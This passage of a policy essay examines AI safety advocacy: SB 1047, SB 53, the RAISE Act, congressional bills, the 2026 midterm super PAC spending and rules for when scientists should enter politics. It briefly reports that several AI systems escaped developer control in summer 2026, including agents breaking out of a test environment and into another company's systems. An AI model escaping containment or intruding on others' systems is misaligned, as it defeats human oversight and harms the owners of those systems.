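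Supporters of the ban tried again that autumn by attaching it to the annual defence bill, and gave up in early December. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband money from states with laws he considered onerous. The order could not repeal a state law by itself. The industry was also turning to elections. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes super PACs that aimed to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promoted them.

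In the summer of 2026, several AI systems escaped their developers' control. By October, Hashim and Irwin (2026) judged in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that overriding state laws without an equivalent federal standard had become "untenable". The late start did the community very little harm in this fight, because it won with the allies it happened to have. It would have been in trouble if Blackburn had kept to the compromise.

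### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to advise him on AI. One of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had criticised SB 1047. In June 2025 the group recommended more openness, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on much the same measures. Newsom signed it that September.

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. It protects employees who raise concerns, and fines can reach $1 million per violation. Wiener left out the requirements for audits and for the ability to shut a model down.

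In New York, Assemblymember Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes got the RAISE Act through the legislature in June 2025. Their version would have banned companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and fined repeat offenders up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, days after Trump's order, but only after legislators agreed to replace much of the text with language based on California's SB 53. Companies will have to report incidents within 72 hours, which is stricter than California's rule, but the maximum fine fell to $3 million.

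Newsom's veto probably weakened the law in both California and New York. If he had signed SB 1047, Hochul would have had a stricter model to copy, and companies already preparing for audits in California would have had less reason to resist them in New York. The defeat also had some benefits. Wiener had a report from the governor's own advisers to support his next bill, SB 53, and Anthropic endorsed it after giving SB 1047 only lukewarm support. Advocates who had started in 2020 might have gone through the same defeat and recovery a few years sooner, but they might also have spent those years on a bill about the wrong kind of AI.

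### Three bills in Congress

By September 2026 the advocates had a broad coalition in Washington but could not get a floor vote. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those bills had reached the House floor. In the Senate, the Republican John Kennedy was about to propose an AI "kill switch", Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and the Republican Josh Hawley had a safety bill. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators did not expect any of these proposals to advance.

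On 16 September, organisations as different as Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies wrote to the Senate's leaders. In their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which lobbies for AI rules, they cited the summer's incidents and several whistleblowers' accounts. They asked for binding safety standards set by the government rather than by the companies, compulsory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed.

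*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that Congress had by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding. It contains no binding federal safety standards, so it falls short of the coalition's main request. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both bills rely on independent organisations for testing.

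The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before any use, even internal. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. The government could also limit how fast a company's models improved and require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The draft is the only one of the three with a Republican backer, Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah. Its emergency powers to halt a model would apply almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

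The strongest argument that an earlier start would have helped in Congress comes from 2023. That September, Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal published a framework that would have required developers of the most advanced models to get a licence from an independent regulator. It was a short outline, and the AI safety community had few people who could turn it into a finished bill and look for more sponsors. With today's staff, advocates could probably have given Congress a text like Schiff's three years earlier. They would still have been short of votes, because hardly any legislator in 2023 expected to lose their seat over AI.

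Legislators may see it differently after the November 2026 elections. According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026), Democrats won both chambers and might end up with 56 Senate seats. They would then need only four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Hashim expects a law stronger than the original FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027, though Trump would still have to sign the bill.

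### Leading the Future and Public First

The AI industry entered election politics first, but only by a few months. Its super PAC network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, much of it promised for later. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million together. The network wanted light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws. It ran one super PAC for each party, copying Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had spent heavily in 2024 to oppose crypto's critics and support its allies.

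Public First launched a few months later to counter it (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026). Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, set it up to support candidates in both parties who wanted stronger safeguards. Anthropic's $40 million went to the network's nonprofit arm on the condition that none of it be spent on elections, so the super PACs had to raise their money elsewhere. Their donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million, and some of the company's researchers.

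The two networks' biggest fight was in June 2026, over the Democratic nomination for a safe House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, the co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Bores's loss showed that Leading the Future could hurt an author of an AI law, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

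After that the industry's network ran into trouble. It reported no new donations in the third quarter. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, and a spokesman for another donor, Ron Conway, said Conway regretted giving anything. Hashim and Irwin note that the network even spent $200,000 supporting a Republican who had co-sponsored an AI kill switch bill. It finished the campaign with more than $20 million unspent.

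### Why the totals differ

Published totals for AI money in these elections range from $29 million to $250 million, and they count different things. The largest, in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), includes about $170 million of cryptocurrency money. *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) counts what people and companies gave instead of what the groups spent. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) covers only the safety side, and *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) covers only groups that favour the industry.

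| Total | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million | White | Spending by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs together |
| Over $180 million | Campaign Legal Center | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and nonprofits on both sides, by late September |
| $79 million | White's tracker, cited by Stan | Spending by AI super PACs on both sides in 68 House and Senate races |
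| $72.3 million | Gage | Independent spending by AI super PACs on both sides, as reported by 6 November |
| $50.7 million | Sledge | The two main networks' spending in primaries only |
| $48 million | Curi | Spending by AI safety groups and individual donors, by mid-October |
| Over $29 million | Rouhandeh | Direct spending by pro-industry groups, without nonprofits that hide their donors |

By Gage's breakdown, the industry's side spent $27.9 million. Safety groups and their populist allies started later but spent $44.4 million, about 60% more. These federal figures leave out state elections, where Meta has its own super PACs, and most lobbying. The industry had hundreds of federal lobbyists before any of these funds existed.

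### What the results can show

Ten of the 17 congressional candidates Public First backed won. They included Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and took the San Francisco seat Pelosi was giving up. According to Gage, the network's Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost.

Leading the Future lost every competitive race it entered in November. Gage counts three such races, while Hashim counts only the Senate race in South Carolina, where the network spent about $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Every candidate the safety side's populist groups opposed lost. Tomorrow Together opposed six and Guardrails Alliance five, but both opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the total was ten.

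Nine of those ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. A super PAC that had picked Republican targets for any other reason would also have done well. Such a swing could also explain Public First's results, even if AI as an issue had no effect on them.

Win rates are a poor measure in any year. Fairshake boasted of winning about 92% of its races, but White found that it won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite and only ten of the 18 competitive ones. The reported losses can mislead too. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White's first count after the election, found cryptocurrency and AI super PACs on the losing side in nine of 12 competitive races, but most of the money they lost was Fairshake's. According to Sledge, only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election by late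 October, so the result hardly tested what their money could do.

Polls don't settle how much AI mattered either. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, caution that the effect on the congressional results is unclear. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, but more said the same about other issues, including corruption and the cost of living. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*, report that when the *New York Times* and Siena let voters name any issue, fewer than 0.5% chose AI or data centres as the most important. The two results are compatible, because many people will agree that an issue matters when a pollster mentions it but would not have raised it themselves.

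Politicians behaved as if the issue could change votes. The Democrats' House campaign committee mentioned AI or data centres in its messaging guidance for almost half of the key battleground races. An advertisement in Montana showed the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warning about extinction. Even a Trump-backed super PAC attacked Democrats for their links to data centres.

Voters were clearer where data centres themselves were on the ballot, going against the industry in 40 of 41 local measures. Gage names Harwood, North Dakota, as the exception. Merchant (2026) reports the same result in *A generative election*, along with an early count by the news site Semafor of more than 30 places. These votes are strong evidence of public anger at the industry, but they were about local building projects, which many residents opposed without thinking about superintelligence.

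### Did the latecomers catch up?

On one reading, AI safety left politics to the industry for years, and this led to a vetoed bill, weakened state laws and no federal statute. On another, the field started late but caught up within a single election cycle because public concern had grown without its help.

For election money, the second reading is mostly right. Public First started only months after its rival, Leading the Future, and Public First's side soon spent more. Leading the Future's threats also helped recruit its opponents. Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor active in New York's effective altruism community, told Axios that he began giving because he didn't want politicians to be afraid to speak about AI. An earlier fund might have been smaller, since some of the donors owe their wealth to the recent AI boom.

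Public opinion also moved without much help from AI safety advocates. Data centres, worries about jobs and the escapes of 2026 did more to make AI an election issue than any of their campaigns. But the second reading shows only that the advocates were lucky, not that starting late was harmless. They could not have known in 2024 that the industry's systems would misbehave so publicly two years later, or that so many towns would turn against data centres.

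The first reading is stronger for legislation. In 2023 and 2024 there were bipartisan Senate meetings, a licensing framework and a California bill on the governor's desk, but the community had few people experienced enough to make the most of them. The industry had a head start of many years in lobbying, compared with months in elections.

### Costs in money and costs in time

Donors can make up for much of what the community lacked. They can pay for advertisements, hire lobbyists who already know the right officials, and promise to defend a legislator whom the industry attacks. The 2026 election suggests they can do this in about a year. Safety money has probably also made legislators less afraid of Leading the Future, which matters more for future votes than the outcome of any particular race.

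Because the community began buying political influence late, it had to accept money from whoever was ready to give it. The largest known donor to the Public First network is Anthropic, which has a business to protect. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model harder. A movement with its own political donors in 2023 would have been freer to oppose such a bill in 2026.

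Lost time is harder to recover. SB 1047 would have required outside audits from January 2026. If Congress passes the SAFE AI Act in March 2027, most of its measures will start around September 2028, 32 months after the SB 1047 audits would have begun. The White House has shortened the gap somewhat by giving the leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external auditors, but a president can drop that demand as easily as Trump revoked Biden's executive order.

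The late start can't be blamed for all 32 months. Newsom might have vetoed SB 1047 even if advocates had spent years preparing for it. If he had signed it, companies facing audits would have had a stronger reason to fight for the federal ban on state laws in 2025, and might have won. The late start probably lowered the chance of having binding safety tests in 2026 from perhaps modest to almost none.

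Meanwhile the companies have grown. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, more than 14 times as much as a year earlier, and has filed to sell shares to the public. After the sale, pension funds and ordinary savers may have a stake in its success, and legislators will hear from them too. Public opposition has also grown, so it is not obvious that AI companies are harder to regulate now than in 2024. But any rules will apply to larger companies with much more capable systems.

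How much the lost time matters depends mostly on how fast AI improves. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in October 2026 that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors without human help, would more likely become possible in 2027 than in 2028. If he is right, most of the SAFE AI Act's rules would take effect after the development they are meant to control. Congress could still shorten the 18-month wait, and the bill's emergency powers would be available from the start, though someone in government would have to be willing to use them.

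## Rules for timing, tested against the cases

Scientists who discover the next dangerous technology will have to choose when to enter politics without knowing how their story ends. It would help them to have a rule that they could apply in advance. People in the disputes over AI and earlier technologies have proposed or implied at least five:

- The consensus rule: wait until most experts agree that the technology is dangerous.
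- The confidence rule: wait until you have a policy that you are confident will help.
- The head-start rule: start before opponents organise or the parties take sides.
- The readiness rule: build political capacity early, and spend it when a policy window opens.
- The lead-time rule: start once the time you need exceeds the time you can be sure of having.

Muehlhauser's wish for strategic clarity was a version of the confidence rule. Green-Lowe came close to the lead-time rule when he urged donors to fund lobbying immediately, because he thought passing a law would take years and superintelligence might arrive sooner. A community can follow more than one rule, for instance by training lobbyists while it waits for experts to agree.

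### Ten cases

The table shows where each of ten campaigns stood on the four clocks when it began. It lists a rule under "good advice" if scientists who followed it would probably have done better than those who ignored it, and under "bad advice" if they would probably have done worse. It leaves out a rule if following it would have made little difference or if its advice is unclear.

| Campaign | Evidence | Spread | Opponents | Parties | Outcome | Good advice | Bad advice |
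|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International control of the bomb, 1944–48 | Bomb under development, then two cities destroyed | One country's project | Churchill, later Stalin | Not split | No agreement | None | None |
| Civilian control of atomic energy, 1945–46 | Two cities destroyed | A few government plants | War Department, with a bill ready | Not split | Civilian commission | None | Consensus, confidence |
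| Nuclear test ban, 1957–63 | Fallout measured, harm disputed | Large arsenals | Weapons scientists and officials | Some left-right division | Ban on all but underground tests | Readiness | Consensus |
| Nuclear winter, 1983 | One early model | Large arsenals | Defenders of the arsenals | Some left-right division | Wide publicity, no treaty | Consensus | None |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Suspected hazard | A few laboratories | None organised | Not split | Moratorium, then national guidelines | Confidence, head start | Consensus |
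| Molecular nanotechnology, 1986–2003 | Calculations only | No working device | None until about 2000 | Not split | Excluded from the US programme | Consensus, lead time | Head start |
| CFCs, 1974–87 | Theory, no measured ozone loss | Products in most homes | Chemical companies, immediately | No lasting split | US spray-can ban, then a treaty | Confidence, readiness | Consensus |
| US climate policy, from 1988 | Strong theory, warming detected | The whole economy | Organised within a year | Split in the 1990s | No federal cap on emissions | Head start, lead time | Consensus |
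| AI safety, from 2023 | Laboratory tests, later escapes | Many millions of users | Hundreds of lobbyists | Voters fairly close | Two state laws, no federal statute | Readiness, lead time | Consensus, confidence |
| Mirror life, from 2024 | Theory and tests on molecules | No organism | None organised | Not split | Pledges, no binding ban | Consensus, head start | Too early to say |

The last two columns are judgments made with hindsight, and another reader could fairly change several of them, so tallying the entries is not a reliable way to test the rules.

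### Waiting for agreement

The consensus rule does worst, since following it would have been a mistake in six of the ten cases. Under this rule, Pauling would never have started his petition, because experts still disagree about the harm from low doses of fallout. Rowland and Molina would have waited at least two years for the National Academy of Sciences to confirm their theory. Going public can also help produce a consensus, because governments fund large studies mainly of dangers they have heard about.

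The rule held up better in cases where delay would do little harm. Sagan could have waited eight weeks for *Science* to publish without missing a vote, and Drexler's critics doubted that his machines could exist. The mirror life scientists used the time to persuade one another in private, including people who had planned to build mirror cells, and nobody was close to making a mirror organism while they did.

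Scientists can often find a policy they are confident in by choosing a narrower one. Berg's committee did not know whether recombinant DNA was dangerous, but it could be fairly sure that pausing two types of experiment for some months would do little harm. Banning CFCs in spray cans was also unlikely to do much harm, because cheap substitutes existed. The confidence rule works badly for people who want to block a proposal. The atomic scientists beat the War Department's bill before they had agreed on an alternative, and would have lost if they had drafted one first.

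### Starting early and staying ready

A community can get a head start only while a technology has few owners. Berg's group had one, but Rowland and Molina could not, because the CFC industry was decades old when they made their discovery. Drexler had about 14 years before the government put substantial funding into nanotechnology and still lost, which is the clearest evidence that arriving first is not enough. The rule also doesn't help those who start late, but they can still achieve something, as the physicists of 1945 and the AI safety donors of 2025 did against organised opponents.

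Readiness has the best theoretical support. Kingdon wrote that successful advocates "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand" (quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*). The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He began with what he calls nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what would prevent it. Someone who spends a decade on one approach to AI safety may find that it was the wrong one, or that others would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done too early could have less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

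Ord did not conclude that people should wait. He argued that nearsightedness matters little when building resources with many uses, such as money, advocates and political influence. An hour spent recruiting people early might produce a hundred hours of work later. So a community that cannot yet choose between a licensing law and a treaty can still get to know the legislators who would vote on either.

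But political influence in Washington needs considerable upkeep, whereas Ord counted it among the improvements that last and need only a little. Congressional staff change jobs often, legislators lose elections, and lobbyists who stop visiting soon lose their contacts. Staying ready costs money every year, even when nothing happens. It also requires someone to recognise an opportunity when it comes and decide to act on it rather than wait for a better one.

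Being ready before a crisis helped in both the test ban and ozone cases. Pauling had been campaigning for years when the Cuban missile crisis made Kennedy and Khrushchev want an agreement. Governments signed a general convention on protecting the ozone layer in March 1985, two months before British scientists reported the Antarctic loss, so diplomats already had a forum for negotiating limits.

### A worked example of waiting

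How long a community should wait to become confident before acting depends on how much influence it loses by waiting. Suppose, for example, that a policy has a 70% chance of helping, worth +10, and a 30% chance of doing harm, worth −8. Acting now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 8 = 4.6 on average.

If the community waits until it knows which is true, it can drop a harmful policy and lose nothing. But by then opponents will have organised and legislators will have made promises to others, so it will have lost a share d of its influence. Waiting is then worth 0.7 × 10 × (1 − d), or 7(1 − d), which is more than 4.6 only if d is below about 34%.

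The table repeats the calculation for other probabilities. The last column converts the threshold into time, assuming the community loses 10% of its remaining influence each year.

| Chance that the policy helps | Value of acting now | Value of waiting | Waiting wins if d is below | Longest worthwhile wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 5(1 − d) | 80% | about 15 years |
| 70% | 4.6 | 7(1 − d) | 34% | about 4 years |
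| 90% | 8.2 | 9(1 − d) | 9% | about 11 months |

There need not be one right date for entering politics. The same community could sensibly press for incident reporting now, since that seems unlikely to backfire, and wait until it knows more before demanding an international halt.

The example assumes that waiting always reveals the answer. If there is only a 50% chance that it does, and the community otherwise has to act on its original estimate, waiting is worth 5.8(1 − d) and the threshold falls from 34% to about 21%. If the community learns nothing by waiting, waiting is never the better choice unless the community's influence is growing. This matters for AI because several people spent years on strategy research with few results.

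Influence can also grow, however. AI safety advocates had far more influence in 2023 than in 2016, mainly because of ChatGPT. For them d was negative, and on these numbers waiting was the right choice at any probability below 100%. But they could not have counted on this growth, and a community with trained lobbyists in 2023 would have gained even more from the same surge of interest.

Another omission is that people learn about a policy by trying to pass it. *An irreversible investment problem with a learning-by-doing feature* (Ekström, Kitapbayev and colleagues, 2024) studies an investor who cannot withdraw money from a project of unknown value, and who learns about it faster the more they have invested. Under some conditions, the investor does best by committing gradually. Advocates are often in this position. A congressional office will not explain its objections to a bill it has not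 seen, and a company has to publish safety reports before anyone can find out whether they are useful.

Passing part of a policy now can therefore be better than either passing all of it now or waiting. Suppose the community would lose 40% of its influence by waiting, so that waiting is worth 7 × 0.6 = 4.2, slightly less than the 4.6 from acting now. The community could instead pass a fifth of the policy immediately, worth 0.2 × 4.6 = 0.92. If staying engaged halves the loss of influence to 20%, the remaining four-fifths is worth 0.8 × 7 × 0.8 = 4.48, for a total of 5.4. This works only if the small version can be repealed if it proves harmful, and if passing it does not let legislators say that they have dealt with the problem.

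*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, makes the same three-way comparison between deploying a system, running a pilot and waiting. In that model, waiting keeps a company flexible but doesn't make it more capable. The paper also cites a warning by the management scholars Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal that a delay is a real option only if someone has a credible right to act later. A company can usually buy the software next year, but a community with no lobbyists, no bill and no allies in Congress may not have that right.

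Finally, the example assumes the danger doesn't change over time. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) includes an exercise about a planner who can cut emissions now or wait for a better estimate of how sensitive the climate is. Waiting can be best if the planner learns quickly and the climate changes slowly, but early action is worth more if learning is slow and the climate could soon pass a tipping point. Researchers have learned a good deal about AI since 2016, but by 2026 the technology was probably advancing faster than they were learning to control it.

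### Counting back from the danger

The lead-time rule requires an estimate of how long politics takes. Suppose a community that starts with nothing needs two years to hire people and build relationships, three to pass a law, and one and a half to put the law into effect, for a total of 6.5 years. These figures are also illustrative, but not far-fetched. Hiring Green-Lowe's small team took a year, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed.

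The time earlier campaigns took to produce a law or rule varied widely. The atomic scientists first met about the War Department's bill ten months before Truman signed a different one. The biologists had national guidelines three years after the conference where they first raised the alarm, and the ban on CFCs in spray cans came less than four years after Rowland and Molina's paper. Congress passed its first major climate law 34 years after Hansen's testimony.

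The other half of the rule is the time a community can be sure of having, which depends on how large a chance of being late it will accept. In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, though he also thought it might well be more than a century away. If 10% is spread evenly over those 20 years, the chance grows by half a percentage point a year. The table shows when someone who needed 6.5 years would have had to start.

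| Acceptable chance of being late | Time available from spring 2016 | Latest start |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 years | Late 2011 |
| 5% | 10 years | Late 2019 |
| 10% | 20 years | Late 2029 |

Karnofsky said "at least" 10%, so these dates are, if anything, too late. Anyone who thought human extinction was at stake would hardly accept a 5% chance of missing the deadline. The community should therefore have been building political capacity when Karnofsky wrote, and arguably before, according to the lead-time rule. He accepted this kind of reasoning for research, and regarded a 20-year horizon as urgent for a philanthropist because fields and institutions grow slowly, but he did not apply that reasoning to lobbying.

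A typical forecast would have led to a very different start date. Ord cited a survey in which the median expert expected an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. Someone who took 2040 as the deadline and counted back 6.5 years would have started in mid-2033.

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) explains why people should give extra weight to the possibility that AI arrives early. If AI comes late, many others will have worked on its dangers by then and one more person adds little, whereas only the people already at work can help if it comes soon. Cotton-Barratt compared the value of work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at the following 50, and asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. Their median estimates were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that present-day work was 1.5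 times as relevant to it, and that the late problem would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so an extra hour spent on early arrival was worth about three times as much as one spent on late arrival.

Cotton-Barratt treated the figure with caution. In a second model, in which work done today attracts more work later, preparing for late arrival was about 50% better. The estimates rested on guesses from five to eight people, and he was comparing kinds of safety work, not lobbying campaigns. Still, he saw that people would neglect the early case because few want to risk 20 years of preparation looking like a waste if AI does not arrive soon.

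By late 2026 the problem had reversed. A group starting from nothing that December would get its first enforced law in mid-2033. Advocates already have staff, money and draft bills, so they can skip the first two years and perhaps much of the next three. Even so, most of the SAFE AI Act's rules are unlikely to apply before the second half of 2028.

That is probably too late on the shortest forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive during 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as AI so good at research that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its AI and employ the world's best human team. They put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly,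 There's No Time*, is a little more cautious and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

Forecasts can also move faster than legislation. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reported that one forecaster's median date for fully automated programming had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. The previous August, the same forecaster had given only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. A community that plans to enter politics just when it expects to be needed can lose a year or more of planned time within a few months.

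When the lead time is already longer than the time available, people following the rule can only choose faster measures, such as emergency powers, demands from a president or limits that the companies agree among themselves. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which puts the quicker step first. But forecasters have been wrong before, and a campaign that uses all its resources preparing for 2027 will have nothing left if the danger comes in 2032. Mowshowitz therefore thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than the short forecasts allow or has no fallback if things take longer.

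### Bills for a crisis

Green-Lowe made the most deliberate attempt to follow the readiness rule in AI. His organisation, the Center for AI Policy (2024), proposed a complete model law that April, when Congress had little more than outlines. A year later it released a revised version, the Responsible AI Act (Center for AI Policy, 2025), which relied more on private auditors and less on officials to make it easier for Republicans to support.

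Under the plan, developers of the most advanced models would have had to pass an independent audit. A small government office would have checked the audits and could have blocked a release if it was not satisfied. The plan also covered liability, security for advanced chips and limited emergency powers. Even people who wanted a complete halt had a reason to like it. A government that decided to stop AI development tomorrow would not know who owned the chips or which models counted as advanced, and it would need months to hire people who could find out. The office would have collected this information in advance.

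Green-Lowe encouraged legislators to pass the bill immediately but doubted they would. He wanted them to be familiar with it by the time something frightened them into acting. His precedents were the PATRIOT Act after the September 2001 attacks, the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis, and the huge welfare payments of 2020. He thought AI safety advocates had already missed one chance in the spring of 2023, when warnings from Bengio and Altman alarmed Congress but the advocates had neither a concrete policy nor a network to promote it.

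His team held 406 meetings with congressional offices in less than two years. Three offices accepted its changes to their AI bills, though none of those bills passed. The group then ran out of money, partly because of its own hiring mistakes, and closed in 2025.

The crisis it had prepared for may have come the following summer. The legal research institute LawAI (2026) records that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious containment failures within a few weeks. In one July incident, OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Other advocates were in Washington by then, and the bills now before Congress contain several of the same ideas, including outside testing and a power to block dangerous models. But the staff who had spent two years getting to know the relevant offices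 had lost their jobs a year before these failures.

Even a well-timed bill needs more than a disaster to pass. Brookings cites the political scientist Thomas Birkland's finding that whether a crisis opens a policy window depends on how clear its causes and harms are and whether organised groups are ready to act. Brookings also describes later research that splits the window into two stages. In the first, a crisis leads politicians to commit to doing something. In the second, they bargain over what to do, and party leaders and others with a veto can stop them. AI got through the first stage in the summer of 2026. By December, Congress had three serious bills but had passed none.

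A model bill is most useful in the first stage, when legislators are looking for a text. The second stage requires allies who can offer votes, which a team of ten could not supply. Another study that Brookings reviews found that social media discussion of AI led Congress to pay more attention when it was about economics, but not when it was about ethics. Lobbyists may therefore have to do more to get Congress's attention after a scare about control than after one about jobs.

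Planning around a crisis is risky. Legislators in a hurry may pass something harsh and badly aimed, and many people regard the PATRIOT Act as an example. A bill written for one kind of accident may not suit the one that happens. Green-Lowe's bill relied partly on computing power thresholds that he admitted might be meaningless by 2028, so it created an office to update them. For people worried about extinction, the plan also depends on the first serious accident being small enough to survive.

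### Few cases and forgotten failures

Ten cases are too few to establish any of these rules. Most are American, and they are not independent. The biologists of 1974 knew what had happened to the physicists, and the mirror life scientists could learn from Asilomar, so some of the patterns may come from imitation.

Each outcome also has several possible causes. A campaign may succeed because it started at the right time, asked for little, faced a weak industry, had a cheap substitute or benefited from a well-timed disaster. If each of these five factors is either present or absent, there are 32 possible combinations, and ten cases can cover at most ten. The CFC campaign had nearly all the advantages and the climate campaign had few, so comparing the two cannot show how much any one advantage mattered.

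Failed campaigns are also easier to forget than successful ones, which can make early action look more effective than it is. Suppose scientists started 100 early campaigns and 20 succeeded. If historians wrote about 15 of the successes but only 10 of the 80 failures, a reader would conclude from those 25 cases that early campaigns work 60% of the time, when the true figure is 20%. Real examples of forgotten failures include the 1992 warning about mirror life and the ethicists' campaign against in vitro fertilisation.

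Quiet successes also go missing from the historical record. If an engineer persuades an official over lunch to change a safety standard, there may be no campaign for a historian to find. This makes expert channels look weaker than they are, especially beside public movements, which leave behind newspapers and petitions.

A fairer test would start from warnings rather than outcomes. Researchers could list every technological danger that scientists raised before congressional committees in, say, 1975. They would record how early each warning came and what the witnesses asked for before looking up what happened. This would include many of the missing failures and false alarms, though it would still leave out people who never got a hearing.

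Archival research cannot fill the last gap, because every recorded case comes from a civilisation that survived. The table therefore cannot include a community that waited too long to prevent extinction, which would be the worst result of starting late.
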